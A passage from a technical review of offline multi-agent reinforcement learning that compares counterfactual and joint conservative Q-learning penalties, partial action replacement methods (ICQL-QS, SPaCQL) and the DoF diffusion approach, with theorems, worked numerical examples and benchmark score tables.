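$$\Delta_{\text{joint}}(s) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a}|s)\left[\frac{\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a}|s)}{\boldsymbol{\beta}(\mathbf{a}|s)} - 1\right].$$

With $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ equal to the policy, one update lowers the policy's average value by $\alpha$ times this amount. It is zero when the policy matches the data. Now let $\Delta_i$ be the same measure for agent $i$ alone. If the agents choose independently of one another, both in the data and under the new policy, then

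$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\Delta_i) - 1.$$

Suppose each agent has two actions, the data contain both equally often, and each new policy always picks the same one. The ratio of new to old probability for that action is $1/0.5 = 2$, so $\Delta_i = 1$ for every agent and $\Delta_{\text{joint}} = 2^n - 1$ for $n$ agents. $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ is therefore 31 for five agents and 1,023 for ten, even though each agent's action is common in the data.

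The penalty for each agent's change also grows with the number of agents that have already changed. When one agent abandons its 50/50 behaviour, the measure goes from 0 to 1. When a fifth does so after four others, it goes from 15 to 31. So the fifth agent's change is worthwhile only if it adds more than $16\alpha$ to the average reward per step, whereas the first needed to add only more than $\alpha$. This discourages coordinated plans, which raise the reward only once every agent has changed.

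### Changing one agent and keeping the others

CFCQL replaces MACQL's first term by a weighted average of $n$ terms, one for each agent:

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a^i\sim\mu^i,\;\mathbf{a}^{-i}\sim\boldsymbol{\beta}^{-i}}\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;\mathbf{a}\sim\boldsymbol{\beta}}\,Q(s,\mathbf{a})\Big) + \mathcal{E}(Q)$$

$\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. In the $i$-th term, agent $i$'s action comes from $\mu^i$, which favours high-value actions, and its teammates' actions come from the data. The weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The critic is still a single function of the joint action, so the value it assigns to one agent's action can depend on what the teammates do. "Counterfactual" refers to a credit-assignment method, described later, that also varies one agent's action while holding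 the others fixed.

For one recorded joint action of the five warehouse robots, training evaluates each robot's three options in turn while keeping the other four robots' actions as recorded, for a total of 15 evaluations. MACQL's sum covers all 243 joint actions, and for larger problems Shao and colleagues estimate this sum from a random sample of them.

CFCQL's measure of departure is an average instead of a product:

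$$\Delta_{CF} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\Delta_i$$

In the two-action example it stays at 1 for any number of agents.

The weights decide whose departure counts most. Equal weights, $\lambda_i = 1/n$, are the simplest choice, but they dilute the penalty when few agents change. If only one agent in ten departs from the data, $\Delta_{CF}$ is 0.1, where the joint measure would be 1. Placing all the weight on the agent furthest from the data avoids this but leaves the other nine without a penalty. Shao and colleagues choose something in between:

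$$\lambda_i(s) = \frac{\exp(\tau d_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\tau d_j)}, \qquad d_i = \mathbb{E}_{a^i\sim\pi^i}\left[\frac{\pi^i(a^i|s)}{\beta^i(a^i|s)}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ (unrelated to the expectile level with the same symbol) controls how the weight is divided among agents. At $\tau = 0$ all weights are equal, and as $\tau$ grows the weight of the agent furthest from the data approaches 1. With two agents at $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 1$, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

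Computing $d_i$ requires an estimate of $\beta^i$, the agent's recorded behaviour. Shao and colleagues train an imitation network for discrete actions and a generative model for continuous ones. For discrete actions, the ratio fluctuated so much that they replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their appendix prints this version with a minus sign, which contradicts the stated aim because it would give the agent furthest from the data the smallest weight. Changing $\tau$ had little effect in their tests, and all the main results for the particle environments use $\tau = 0$.

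### The four theorems

**Theorem 4.1** carries CQL's guarantee over to teams. Let $V^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s)$ be the policy's true value and $\hat{V}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s)$ its average value under the CFCQL critic. When $\mu^i = \pi^i$ for every agent, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat{V}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) \le V^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) - \alpha\big[(I-\gamma P^{\boldsymbol{\pi}})^{-1}\Delta_{CF}\big](s) + \left[(I-\gamma P^{\boldsymbol{\pi}})^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{|D|}}\right](s).$$

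The second term on the right is the penalty, added up over future steps. The last term allows for errors from limited data, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|D|$ is the number of records of each state, and $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on how random the environment is. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the data error, the critic does not overestimate the policy's value on average. As in single-agent CQL, it may still overestimate the values of individual joint actions.

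**Theorem 4.2** compares the two penalties. $\Delta_{CF}$ is never larger than $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$, and

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{joint}}(s)}{\Delta_{CF}(s)} \ge \exp\Big(\sum_{i\neq j} KL\big(\pi^i(s)\,\|\,\beta^i(s)\big)\Big),$$

where $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $j$ is the agent furthest from the data. In the two-action example each divergence is $\ln 2$, so the bound is $2^{n-1}$:

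| Agents | $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ | $\Delta_{CF}$ | Lower bound on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 512 |

Agents that keep their recorded behaviour add nothing to the exponent. The growth depends on how many agents change their behaviour and by how much.

This comparison uses the same $\alpha$ for both methods, but a MACQL user can choose a different one. By Theorem 4.1 and its single-agent original, the $\alpha$ needed to rule out overestimation is inversely proportional to the measure of departure. With five agents in the example, MACQL could use an $\alpha$ 31 times smaller and lower the policy's average value by as much as CFCQL does. Tuning $\alpha$ fails when departure varies between states. Suppose one agent changes in some states and all five change in others. The joint measure is then 1 in the first group and 31 in the second,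 while CFCQL's measure with equal weights is 0.2 and 1. An $\alpha$ that suits the first group is 31 times too large for the second under MACQL, and 5 times too large under CFCQL. With ten agents, the factors are 1,023 and 10.

**Theorem 4.3** concerns the return $J$ of the finished policies. It assumes that in every state each agent takes each of its actions with probability at least $\epsilon$ in the data. With high probability,

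$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{MA}) \ge J(\boldsymbol{\pi}^*) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon^n}-1\Big) - \text{sampling error},$$

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{CF}) \ge J(\boldsymbol{\pi}^*) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}-1\Big) - \text{sampling error},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}^*$ is the best possible policy and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{MA}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{CF}$ are the policies that the two methods produce. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and five agents, the factors in brackets are 99,999 and 9. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ the fraction in front equals 1. For a warehouse team whose best possible return is 100, CFCQL then guarantees a return within 9 of the best, apart from sampling error, whereas MACQL's guarantee has no content. Shao and colleagues treat the sampling error as a constant of the environment and dataset. It depends on the number of records per state,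 however, and a larger team usually has more joint states to cover, so this part of the loss can still grow with the team.

**Theorem 4.4** compares the policies with the behaviour policy. Under the same assumption,

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{MA}) \ge J(\boldsymbol{\beta}) - \zeta^{MA} \quad\text{and}\quad J(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{CF}) \ge J(\boldsymbol{\beta}) - \zeta^{CF},$$

and CFCQL has the better guarantee, $\zeta^{CF} \le \zeta^{MA}$, once

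$$n \ge \log_{1/\epsilon}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + K\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}-1\Big)\Big).$$

$K$ combines the terms that account for limited data, and it is large when there are few records or $\alpha$ is small. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a $K$ of 100 requires at least three agents, and a $K$ of 10,000 requires at least five.

The exponential part of $\zeta^{MA}$ comes partly from how the proof bounds the loss. Both methods in effect choose the policy with the highest return in the environment estimated from the dataset, minus a penalty proportional to the policy's departure from the data. The proof compares the chosen policy with the best policy, whose penalty may be huge. Shao and colleagues note in their appendix that the derivation allows a comparison with any policy, including the behaviour policy, which has no penalty. That comparison shows that the chosen policy is at least as good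 as the behaviour policy in the estimated environment, for both MACQL and CFCQL and with any number of agents. A heavy joint penalty should therefore stop a team from improving on its data but should not, on its own, make the team much worse than its data.

### Equal Line and the particle environments

Shao and colleagues built a task called Equal Line to test the effect of team size. The agents start close together on a line and must spread out until the gaps between them are equal. Each has 11 actions: staying put, or moving one of five distances in either direction. The team's reward depends on how much its smallest gap has grown. The data are 1,000 trajectories from a fully trained QMIX policy. As the number of agents increased, MACQL's performance relative to the behaviour policy fell sharply, while CFCQL's stayed roughly constant.

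The direction of the result agrees with the theorems, but the setting does not meet their assumption. With 11 actions, $\epsilon$ can be at most $1/11$, and a trained expert takes many of them rarely or never. Excess caution alone would also not explain the size of MACQL's drop, since a team that stayed close to these data would have done nearly as well as the expert.

In the particle environments, Shao and colleagues used Pan and colleagues' datasets. The third task, World, has four slow agents chasing two faster opponents. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the normalised score over five random seeds. Shao and colleagues took the scores for per-agent CQL and OMAR from Pan and colleagues' paper.

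| Task | Data | CQL per agent | OMAR | MACQL | CFCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Random | 24.0 ± 9.8 | 34.4 ± 5.3 | 45.6 ± 8.7 | 62.2 ± 8.1 |
| | Medium-replay | 20.0 ± 8.4 | 37.9 ± 12.3 | 25.5 ± 5.9 | 52.2 ± 9.6 |
| | Medium | 34.1 ± 7.2 | 47.9 ± 18.9 | 14.3 ± 20.2 | 65.0 ± 10.2 |
| | Expert | 98.2 ± 5.2 | 114.9 ± 2.6 | 12.2 ± 31.0 | 112.0 ± 4.0 |
| Predator-prey | Random | 5.0 ± 8.2 | 11.1 ± 2.8 | 25.2 ± 11.5 | 78.5 ± 15.6 |
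| | Medium-replay | 24.8 ± 17.3 | 47.1 ± 15.3 | 11.9 ± 9.2 | 71.1 ± 6.0 |
| | Medium | 61.7 ± 23.1 | 66.7 ± 23.2 | 55.0 ± 43.2 | 68.5 ± 21.8 |
| | Expert | 93.9 ± 14.0 | 116.2 ± 19.8 | 108.4 ± 21.5 | 118.2 ± 13.1 |
| World | Random | 0.6 ± 2.0 | 5.9 ± 5.2 | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 68.0 ± 20.8 |
| | Medium-replay | 29.6 ± 13.8 | 42.9 ± 19.5 | 13.2 ± 16.2 | 73.4 ± 23.2 |
| | Medium | 58.6 ± 11.2 | 74.6 ± 11.5 | 67.4 ± 48.4 | 93.8 ± 31.8 |
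| | Expert | 71.9 ± 28.1 | 110.4 ± 25.7 | 99.7 ± 31.0 | 119.7 ± 26.4 |

CFCQL has the highest mean on 11 of the 12 datasets, even when the comparison includes ICQ, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning. OMAR leads on the other one, expert data from cooperative navigation. On eight of the 11, however, CFCQL's one-standard-deviation range overlaps with the runner-up's. Its three clear wins are on random and medium-replay data from predator-prey and random data from World. On medium and expert data from predator-prey, CFCQL leads OMAR by about 2 points with standard deviations of 13 to 23, so those results don't show which method is better.

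In cooperative navigation, MACQL's score falls from 45.6 on random data to 12.2 on expert data, which contain far better behaviour but less variety. The formula for $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ may explain the drop, because dividing by the small probabilities in narrow data makes the penalty very large. However, MACQL scored 108.4 on expert data in predator-prey, which does not fit this explanation.

The comparison also depends on how well the other methods were tuned. After Kim and Sycara adjusted the balance between imitation and critic values in TD3+BC, it surpassed CFCQL's published mean on nine of the 12 datasets. On random data from predator-prey, their TD3+BC scored 105.0, compared with 5.7 in the earlier papers. A method can thus learn from poor data in these tasks without a careful penalty on unseen actions, and the large margins over older methods partly reflect weak settings for those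 methods. *MASTARS* (2026), which generates artificial trajectories to enlarge multi-agent datasets, still lists CFCQL and OMAR among earlier methods for coping with large joint action spaces.

### Larger joint action spaces in StarCraft

For StarCraft, Shao and colleagues collected their own data on four maps, with 5,000 trajectories in each dataset except medium-replay. CFCQL had the best or joint-best average win rate on 13 of the 16 datasets. Many margins are again small. On medium data from 5m_vs_6m, CFCQL won 29% of battles and behaviour cloning won 28%. The margins are much larger on medium data from 2s3z, where CFCQL won 40% and the next best method 19%, and on mixed data from 3s_vs_5z, where CFCQL won 60% and the next best method 21%.

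The gap to MACQL is largest on expert data from the harder maps:

| Map | Agents | Behaviour cloning | MACQL | CFCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 98% ± 2 | 92% ± 5 | 99% ± 1 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 97% ± 2 | 58% ± 34 | 99% ± 1 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 82% ± 4 | 1% ± 1 | 84% ± 3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 60% ± 4 | 0% ± 0 | 70% ± 6 |

The number of agents cannot be the whole explanation, because 2s3z and 5m_vs_6m both have five and MACQL's results on them differ widely. Shao and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the maps. On 6h_vs_8z, MACQL won no games, although simply copying the data won 60%. A penalty that only discouraged departures from the data should have led to something like copying.

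One possible cause is how the penalty is estimated. MACQL needs the logarithm of a sum over all joint actions, which Shao and colleagues approximate from a sample. Kumar and colleagues had warned that such estimates vary greatly when there are many possible actions, and suggested another form of the penalty for those cases. When actions are discrete, CFCQL avoids this problem because each of its sums covers only one agent's actions. If this is the cause, CFCQL's advantage on these maps comes partly from having a penalty that is easier to compute. A better implementation of MACQL might then narrow the gap, so the later re-tests of MACQL are relevant.

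On 6h_vs_8z with expert data, implicit Q-learning had a win rate of 67%, within the spread of CFCQL's 70%. These results support changing one agent at a time over penalising the joint action, but they show little advantage for CFCQL over learning from recorded actions when those actions are good. On the same map, Shao and colleagues also trained CFCQL to convergence on 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 trajectories, drawn from a set of 50,000, and its win rate increased with the size of the dataset.

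### Joint actions that the penalty never reaches

The theorems assume that the agents acted independently of one another in each state when the data was collected. The results on returns also assume that every agent tried every action in every state. Together, these assumptions imply that every joint action has some chance of appearing in the data, so one could be missing only because the dataset is too small. In the narrow aisle, the joint action of both robots driving in is missing because the robots avoided it. If they had acted independently, their separate records imply that they would have driven in together a quarter of the time, but they never did.

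CFCQL's penalty lowers the value of both robots entering at once, because when the second robot's recorded action is to drive in, the penalty also covers driving in for the first. *Partial Action Replacement* points out that when expert teammates coordinate closely, changing even one agent's action can produce a combination far from the data. The penalty still applies to the right combinations in that case, but the theorems no longer describe its size.

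Joint actions in which several agents depart from the data are a greater problem. Suppose five robots have three actions each, and in some state of the dataset they all always wait. Changing one robot's action at a time produces 10 new joint actions. The other 232, including "everyone moves up", change the actions of at least two robots. CFCQL never lowers their values directly, and the dataset has no examples that would correct them. With ten robots, the penalty applies to only 20 of the 59,048 new joint actions.

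How much this matters depends on the critic. For discrete actions, CFCQL uses QMIX, in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. If the penalty makes moving up worse than waiting for each robot separately, QMIX cannot assign a higher value to "everyone moves up" than to "everyone waits". The penalties on changes by one robot therefore carry over to changes by several. For continuous actions, CFCQL uses MADDPG's central critic, which has no such restriction and can give a low value to each robot's change alone but a very high value to all five changes at once.

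MADDPG-style training would then lead the actors towards that high value. Shao and colleagues give this as their reason for updating the policies one at a time as well. For each agent, they follow

$$\nabla_{a^i}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\mathbf{a}^{-i}\sim D,\;a^i\sim\pi^i}\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

which improves the agent's action against its teammates' *recorded* actions. Training then uses the critic only where the penalty has acted on it. This adds a different weakness, since an agent can adapt to teammates who no longer behave as they did in the record, and two small games discussed later show the consequences.

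Shao and colleagues tested the importance of this step on HalfCheetah, with the robot's joints split between two agents:

| Data | CFCQL | CFCQL with MADDPG's policy update | MACQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.7 ± 4.0 | 23.9 ± 9.2 | 5.3 ± 0.5 |
| Medium-replay | 59.5 ± 8.2 | 43.5 ± 5.6 | 36.7 ± 7.1 |
| Medium | 80.5 ± 9.6 | 43.8 ± 7.8 | 51.5 ± 26.7 |
| Expert | 118.5 ± 4.9 | 3.7 ± 3.1 | 50.1 ± 20.1 |

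On expert data, CFCQL loses almost its entire score without the one-agent policy update and scores far below MACQL. The middle column keeps the counterfactual penalty but updates the policies together, so the difference between its scores and MACQL's comes mainly from the penalty. Its scores are clearly higher than MACQL's only on random data, and the ranges overlap on medium-replay and medium data. Most of the gain on this task therefore depends on the policy update, which the comparison of $\Delta_{CF}$ with $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ does not cover. The task also has only two agents, so it provides little evidence about growth with team size.

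Even the complete method can return less than the average in its dataset. Kim and Sycara report CFCQL's raw returns on other MuJoCo datasets. On expert data from Hopper, a one-legged robot split among three agents, CFCQL returned 718.5 against a dataset average of 2,452. On a mixture of medium and expert data from Ant, a four-legged robot, it returned 613 against an average of 1,737. But on HalfCheetah with six agents, it returned 4,999 from expert data that averaged 2,785. Theorem 4.4 assumes full coverage, which narrow expert data violate, so the failures don't refute it. They do show that its guarantee of safe improvement does not extend to the kind of data a well-run system would produce.

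Choosing $\alpha$ is also harder for such data. In tests on World, the value of $\alpha$ affected the team's performance more on medium and expert data than on random and medium-replay data.

Shao and colleagues state two further limits. With discrete actions, CFCQL inherits QMIX's limits on which team problems it can represent. With continuous actions, each sample updates only one agent's policy, which may make training slower than when agents learn independently. A third limit follows from the loss, because the penalty changes one agent's action at a time while the Bellman target uses new actions for all agents in the next state. Values that were never penalised can therefore still enter training.

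## Changing only some agents' actions in the learning target

Jin and Montana's *Partial Action Replacement* extends CFCQL's idea from the penalty to the critic's target. For the next state, some agents take the actions their current policies propose, and the others keep their logged actions. Their methods combine the penalty, which lowers the critic's values at unseen joint actions, with replacement, which limits how often those values enter the target.

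In the earlier example of five robots that always wait, CFCQL's penalty covers only 10 of the 242 unseen joint actions, but its target may use any of the 242. If the target changes at most one robot's action, it uses either the recorded joint action or one of those 10, so training relies only on values that the data or the penalty has corrected.

### One new action per target

The simplest version is *individual conservative Q-learning with Q-sharing* (ICQL-QS). For each agent $i$ it computes a separate target,

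$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a'^{\,i}, \mathbf{a}'^{\,-i}),$$

where $a'^{\,i}$ comes from the agent's current policy and $\mathbf{a}'^{\,-i}$ from the log. All agents share one critic, and training averages their losses. Jin and Montana prove that this gives the same gradient as moving the critic towards the average of the $n$ targets. They see this as an implicit form of coordination, because each agent's update changes the values of all joint actions. However, none of the targets shows what happens when two agents change together.

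The critic therefore evaluates a different team from the one that will run. With five robots, its values approximate the return of a team in which one randomly chosen robot follows its new policy at each step and the other four behave as they did in the log. If those four behaved badly, the critic will usually undervalue a good new team. But the target requires less extrapolation. On random data from cooperative navigation, Jin and Montana found that several critics disagreed clearly less when the target replaced only one agent's action. On expert data, disagreement was similar under both kinds of target for most of training.

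Shao and colleagues had already tried this target on HalfCheetah with two agents, in an appendix to the CFCQL paper. It raised CFCQL's score on random data from 39.7 to 48.7. On the other three datasets it made little difference or lowered the score slightly. The largest of these changes was on medium data, where the score fell from 80.5 to 76.2.

### Mixing different numbers of new actions

*Soft partial conservative Q-learning* (SPaCQL), the main method in the 2025 paper, does not fix the number of replaced agents. For every $k$ from 1 to $n$, it draws $k$ agents at random, gives them new actions and keeps the recorded actions of the rest. The result is a joint action $\mathbf{a}'^{(k)}$, and the corresponding update is

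$$\mathcal{T}^{(k)}Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',\mathbf{a}'^{(k)})\big].$$

At $k=1$ this is the average of the ICQL-QS targets, and at $k=n$ it is the ordinary target with new actions for everyone.

SPaCQL trains ten critics and uses their disagreement to decide how much each $k$ counts. Let $u_k$ be the standard deviation of the ten values at $\mathbf{a}'^{(k)}$. The weights and the target are

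$$w_k = \frac{1/u_k}{\sum_{m} 1/u_m}, \qquad y = r + \gamma\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \min_{j} Q_j(s',\mathbf{a}'^{(k)}).$$

SPaCQL takes the minimum over slowly updated copies of the ten critics, so every term already uses the lowest estimate. It also keeps CFCQL's penalty and one-agent policy update.

Suppose three robots earn a reward of 1. In the next state, the log has them wait, move up and wait, while their current policies propose up, down and up. The critics' values below are invented:

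| $k$ | Robots replaced | Joint action | Mean of ten critics | $u_k$ | Lowest critic | $w_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | wait, down, wait | 20.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | up, up, up | 23.5 | 1 | 22 | 0.31 |
| 3 | all | up, down, up | 34 | 4 | 28 | 0.08 |

The weighted average of the lowest values is 21.2, so the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 21.2 \approx 22.0$. An ordinary target with one typical critic would be $1 + 0.99 \times 34 \approx 34.7$. Taking the lowest of ten critics without partial replacement would reduce it to 28.7. Almost half of the reduction from 34.7 to 22.0 therefore comes from using ten critics and the rest from the weighting, which matters for interpreting the scores.

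The weights depend only on relative disagreement. If the critics disagree equally at all three joint actions, each action gets a weight of one third, whether the disagreement is small or large. The critics can also agree on a wrong value, because all ten train on the same records and towards the same target. SPaCQL then gives that value a high weight.

Jin and Montana point out that each $\mathcal{T}^{(k)}$ is a contraction, so one exact update shrinks the largest difference between any two Q-functions by at least the factor $\gamma$. Repeated updates with fixed weights therefore converge to a single Q-function. The ordinary target's update is also a contraction, yet the values in the five-agent example exploded because the network extrapolates upwards. The convergence argument also assumes fixed weights, whereas SPaCQL's weights change with the critics.

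### The linear bound on distribution shift

The theory behind partial replacement measures departures from the data by *total variation* (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $d^{S}$ describe how often the team visits each state when the agents in a group $S$ follow their new policies and the others behave as recorded, with later visits discounted. Let $d^{\boldsymbol{\beta}}$ be the same for the recorded team. If the recorded agents acted independently of one another in each state, then

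$$TV(d^{S}, d^{\boldsymbol{\beta}}) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i\in S} TV(\pi^i,\beta^i).$$

The proof has two steps. First, changing the agents' policies one after another changes the joint action probabilities by at most the sum of the individual changes. Second, each change can also lead the team to different states, and summing this effect over future steps gives the factor in front.

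Jin and Montana then bound the error in the critic's estimate of the new team's value:

$$\big|V^{\boldsymbol{\pi}} - \hat{V}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\big| \;\le\; \|Q^{\boldsymbol{\pi}} - Q^*\|_\infty + \|Q^* - \hat{Q}\|_\infty + \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} TV(\pi^i,\beta^i).$$

$Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best possible policy, $\hat{Q}$ is the critic, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference over all states and joint actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient of the last term is 39,600. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no true value exceeds 100 in absolute value, and a critic that stays in the same range can be wrong by at most 200. The last term alone exceeds 200 once the individual departures add up to about 0.005. With five agents, that is an average of one changed choice in a thousand per agent.

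Policies in the continuous tasks depart much further from the data. They are deterministic, and a policy that always outputs one exact force has a total variation distance of 1 from data spread over a range of forces. With three such agents, the last term would be 118,800.

The bound's second term is already the critic's largest error at any joint action, seen or unseen. By the triangle inequality, the first two terms are therefore enough to bound the error, and the shift term adds nothing. An intermediate step of the proof contains a more useful term, the critic's *average* error on the recorded data. Keeping it in the final result would give a bound that shows how an error on recorded behaviour can grow when the team changes.

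The first term also measures something other than estimation error. Suppose the critic's value estimates for the new policy are exact, but that policy's value is up to 30 below the best policy's. The first two terms then add up to 60, even though the estimation error is 0.

For SPaCQL, Jin and Montana replace the sum in the last term with the average departure per agent times the effective number of replaced agents, $k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_k w_k k$. In the three-robot example, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.46, so the last term is about half as large as with full replacement. But the left-hand side still concerns a team in which all three robots follow their new policies, and using fewer new actions during training doesn't reduce how far that team departs from the data when it runs.

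### What the linear scaling still shows

The bound on shift covers full replacement as well, since $S$ may contain every agent, so linear growth is not special to partial replacement. The contrast with the exponential growth of MACQL's penalty comes largely from a different way of measuring departure. The two measures diverge quickly in the earlier two-action example:

| Agents replaced | Total variation | CQL's measure for the joint action |
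|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 31 |

Total variation can never exceed 1, while CQL's measure divides by probabilities that become tiny in large teams.

Replacing only some agents' actions helps when departures from the data are small. If each of five agents departs from the data in 1% of its choices, replacing one agent's actions changes 1% of the joint actions, and replacing all five agents' actions changes 4.9%. Replacing the actions of $k$ agents instead of all $n$ therefore reduces the share of changed joint actions by a factor of roughly $n/k$.

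Jin and Montana motivate the method by arguing that changing one agent's action in a recorded joint action keeps it closer to known data than changing every agent's, so the network has less to extrapolate. This is plausible for neural networks, but the theorems do not capture it. They use a metric in which any two different joint actions are exactly 1 apart, so an action that differs from the recorded one for a single agent is as far away as one that differs for all five. The evidence for the geometric argument is the scores and the measured disagreement between critics.

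Real teams often do not act independently. For these, the paper adds a term $\kappa$ to the sum of departures:

$$\kappa = \max_s\; TV\Big(\boldsymbol{\beta}(\cdot|s),\; \prod_i \beta^i(\cdot|s)\Big)$$

$\kappa$ measures the difference between the recorded joint actions and those the same agents would have taken if each had chosen independently. In the narrow aisle, only two of the four action combinations occur, while independent robots would produce all four equally often, so $\kappa = 0.5$. Multiplied by 39,600, this adds 19,800 to the bound on the value error.

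Jin and Montana describe $\kappa$ as a penalty that does not depend on the number of agents. It never exceeds 1, but it can grow as agents are added. If all agents always choose the same action as each other, and they choose each of two actions half the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5 for two agents and 0.94 for five. The paper doesn't measure $\kappa$ on any dataset.

### Scores on weak and strong data

The following table compares SPaCQL with CFCQL, ICQL-QS and DoF, a method that generates behaviour with diffusion models. Jin and Montana copied the scores of earlier methods from the papers that reported them.

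| Task | Data | CFCQL | ICQL-QS | SPaCQL | DoF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Random | 62.2 | 77.7 | 78.2 ± 14.0 | 35.9 ± 6.8 |
| | Medium-replay | 52.2 | 58.2 | 71.9 ± 13.2 | 57.4 ± 6.8 |
| | Medium | 65.0 | 62.5 | 78.6 ± 6.4 | 75.6 ± 8.7 |
| | Expert | 112.0 | 97.2 | 111.9 ± 4.5 | 136.4 ± 3.9 |
| Predator-prey | Random | 78.5 | – | 89.4 ± 13.7 | 16.5 ± 6.3 |
| | Medium-replay | 71.1 | – | 75.0 ± 12.7 | 65.4 ± 12.5 |
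| | Medium | 68.5 | – | 61.9 ± 20.0 | 86.3 ± 10.6 |
| | Expert | 118.2 | – | 111.2 ± 16.4 | 125.6 ± 8.6 |
| World | Random | 68.0 | 89.9 | 94.3 ± 7.4 | 13.1 ± 2.1 |
| | Medium-replay | 73.4 | 82.5 | 105.2 ± 11.1 | 58.6 ± 10.4 |
| | Medium | 93.8 | 88.6 | 98.1 ± 17.7 | 85.2 ± 11.2 |
| | Expert | 119.7 | 106.5 | 112.3 ± 7.8 | 135.2 ± 19.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 39.7 | – | 43.8 ± 4.9 | – |
| | Medium-replay | 59.5 | – | 66.1 ± 3.4 | – |
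| | Medium | 80.5 | – | 70.3 ± 7.8 | – |
| | Expert | 118.5 | – | 110.5 ± 5.9 | – |

SPaCQL has the best mean in the paper's comparison on 10 of the 16 datasets, including all eight random and medium-replay ones. On each of the ten, its one-standard-deviation range overlaps with CFCQL's, so no single result is conclusive. The consistency across the eight is better evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, SPaCQL would beat CFCQL on all eight about once in 256 tries.

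The comparison does not include the retuned TD3+BC of Kim and Sycara, which scored 105.0 on random data from predator-prey, well above SPaCQL's 89.4.

Replacing one agent's action accounts for most of SPaCQL's gain over CFCQL on random data from World (21.9 of 26.3 points), but less than a third of it on medium-replay data from the same task (9.1 of 31.8). The rest could come from the mixture or from taking the lowest of ten critics' estimates. A run of CFCQL with ten critics would separate these two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

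ICQL-QS's success on random data is somewhat surprising, because its critic's estimate of the new team is least accurate when the recorded teammates act at random. Apparently, the errors in a target with new actions for all agents do more harm than this inaccuracy.

### Why expert data reverse the ranking

Jin and Montana explain the ranking by how closely the agents' recorded actions depend on one another. Random agents act independently, so one agent's new action probably appears somewhere in the data alongside its teammates' recorded actions. When experts coordinate closely, changing even one agent's action can produce a joint action that the data doesn't contain. A target that changes only one agent's action also cannot reflect the benefit of a manoeuvre that requires several agents to change theirs.

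SPaCQL's weights move in the direction this explanation predicts. The weight for one replaced agent ($k=1$) dominates on random and medium-replay data, and the weights for two and three rise on expert data. However, the published plot rescales the weights, so it shows their trends better than their actual sizes.

The way researchers make these datasets complicates the explanation. In these tasks each agent acts on its own observations, as Pan and colleagues describe, and expert data come from a single trained team. Given the state, such agents choose nearly independently, so $\kappa$ should be small. Medium-replay data mix many stages of training. If an early team always went left and a later one always went right, pooling their records gives $\kappa = 0.5$, even though $\kappa$ is 0 for each team alone. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* describes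 offline datasets as often mixing different cooperative behaviours. Judged by $\kappa$, SPaCQL does well on data that violate the independence assumption and falls behind when the assumption roughly holds.

The lack of variety in expert data may explain the results on it better than $\kappa$ does. If an expert robot nearly always takes the same action in a given state, any new action it takes is unfamiliar, whatever its teammates do. Policies trained on such data also tend to stay close to it, so the ordinary target has fewer errors for partial replacement to remove, while SPaCQL still has the disadvantage of its pessimistic minimum.

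*DoF* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem differently. It trains one *diffusion model* for the whole team, built from smaller models, one for each agent. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. At execution, each agent uses its own model to generate an action or a planned trajectory. The size of that model's input stays the same however many agents there are.

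DoF's design rule requires the separately generated outputs to have the same joint distribution as those of the full model. This extends the individual-global-max property from choosing the best action to generating whole distributions. In the particle environments, DoF scores highest on all three expert datasets, with 136.4 in cooperative navigation. On the random datasets it scores between 13.1 and 35.9, as expected of a method that learns to generate behaviour like the logged behaviour.

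DoF's lead may not come from modelling dependence between agents. Under the design rule, the joint distribution is a product of one distribution per agent, so it cannot represent two robots that each go half of the time but never together, unless their observations indicate whose turn it is.

### Learning how many agents to replace

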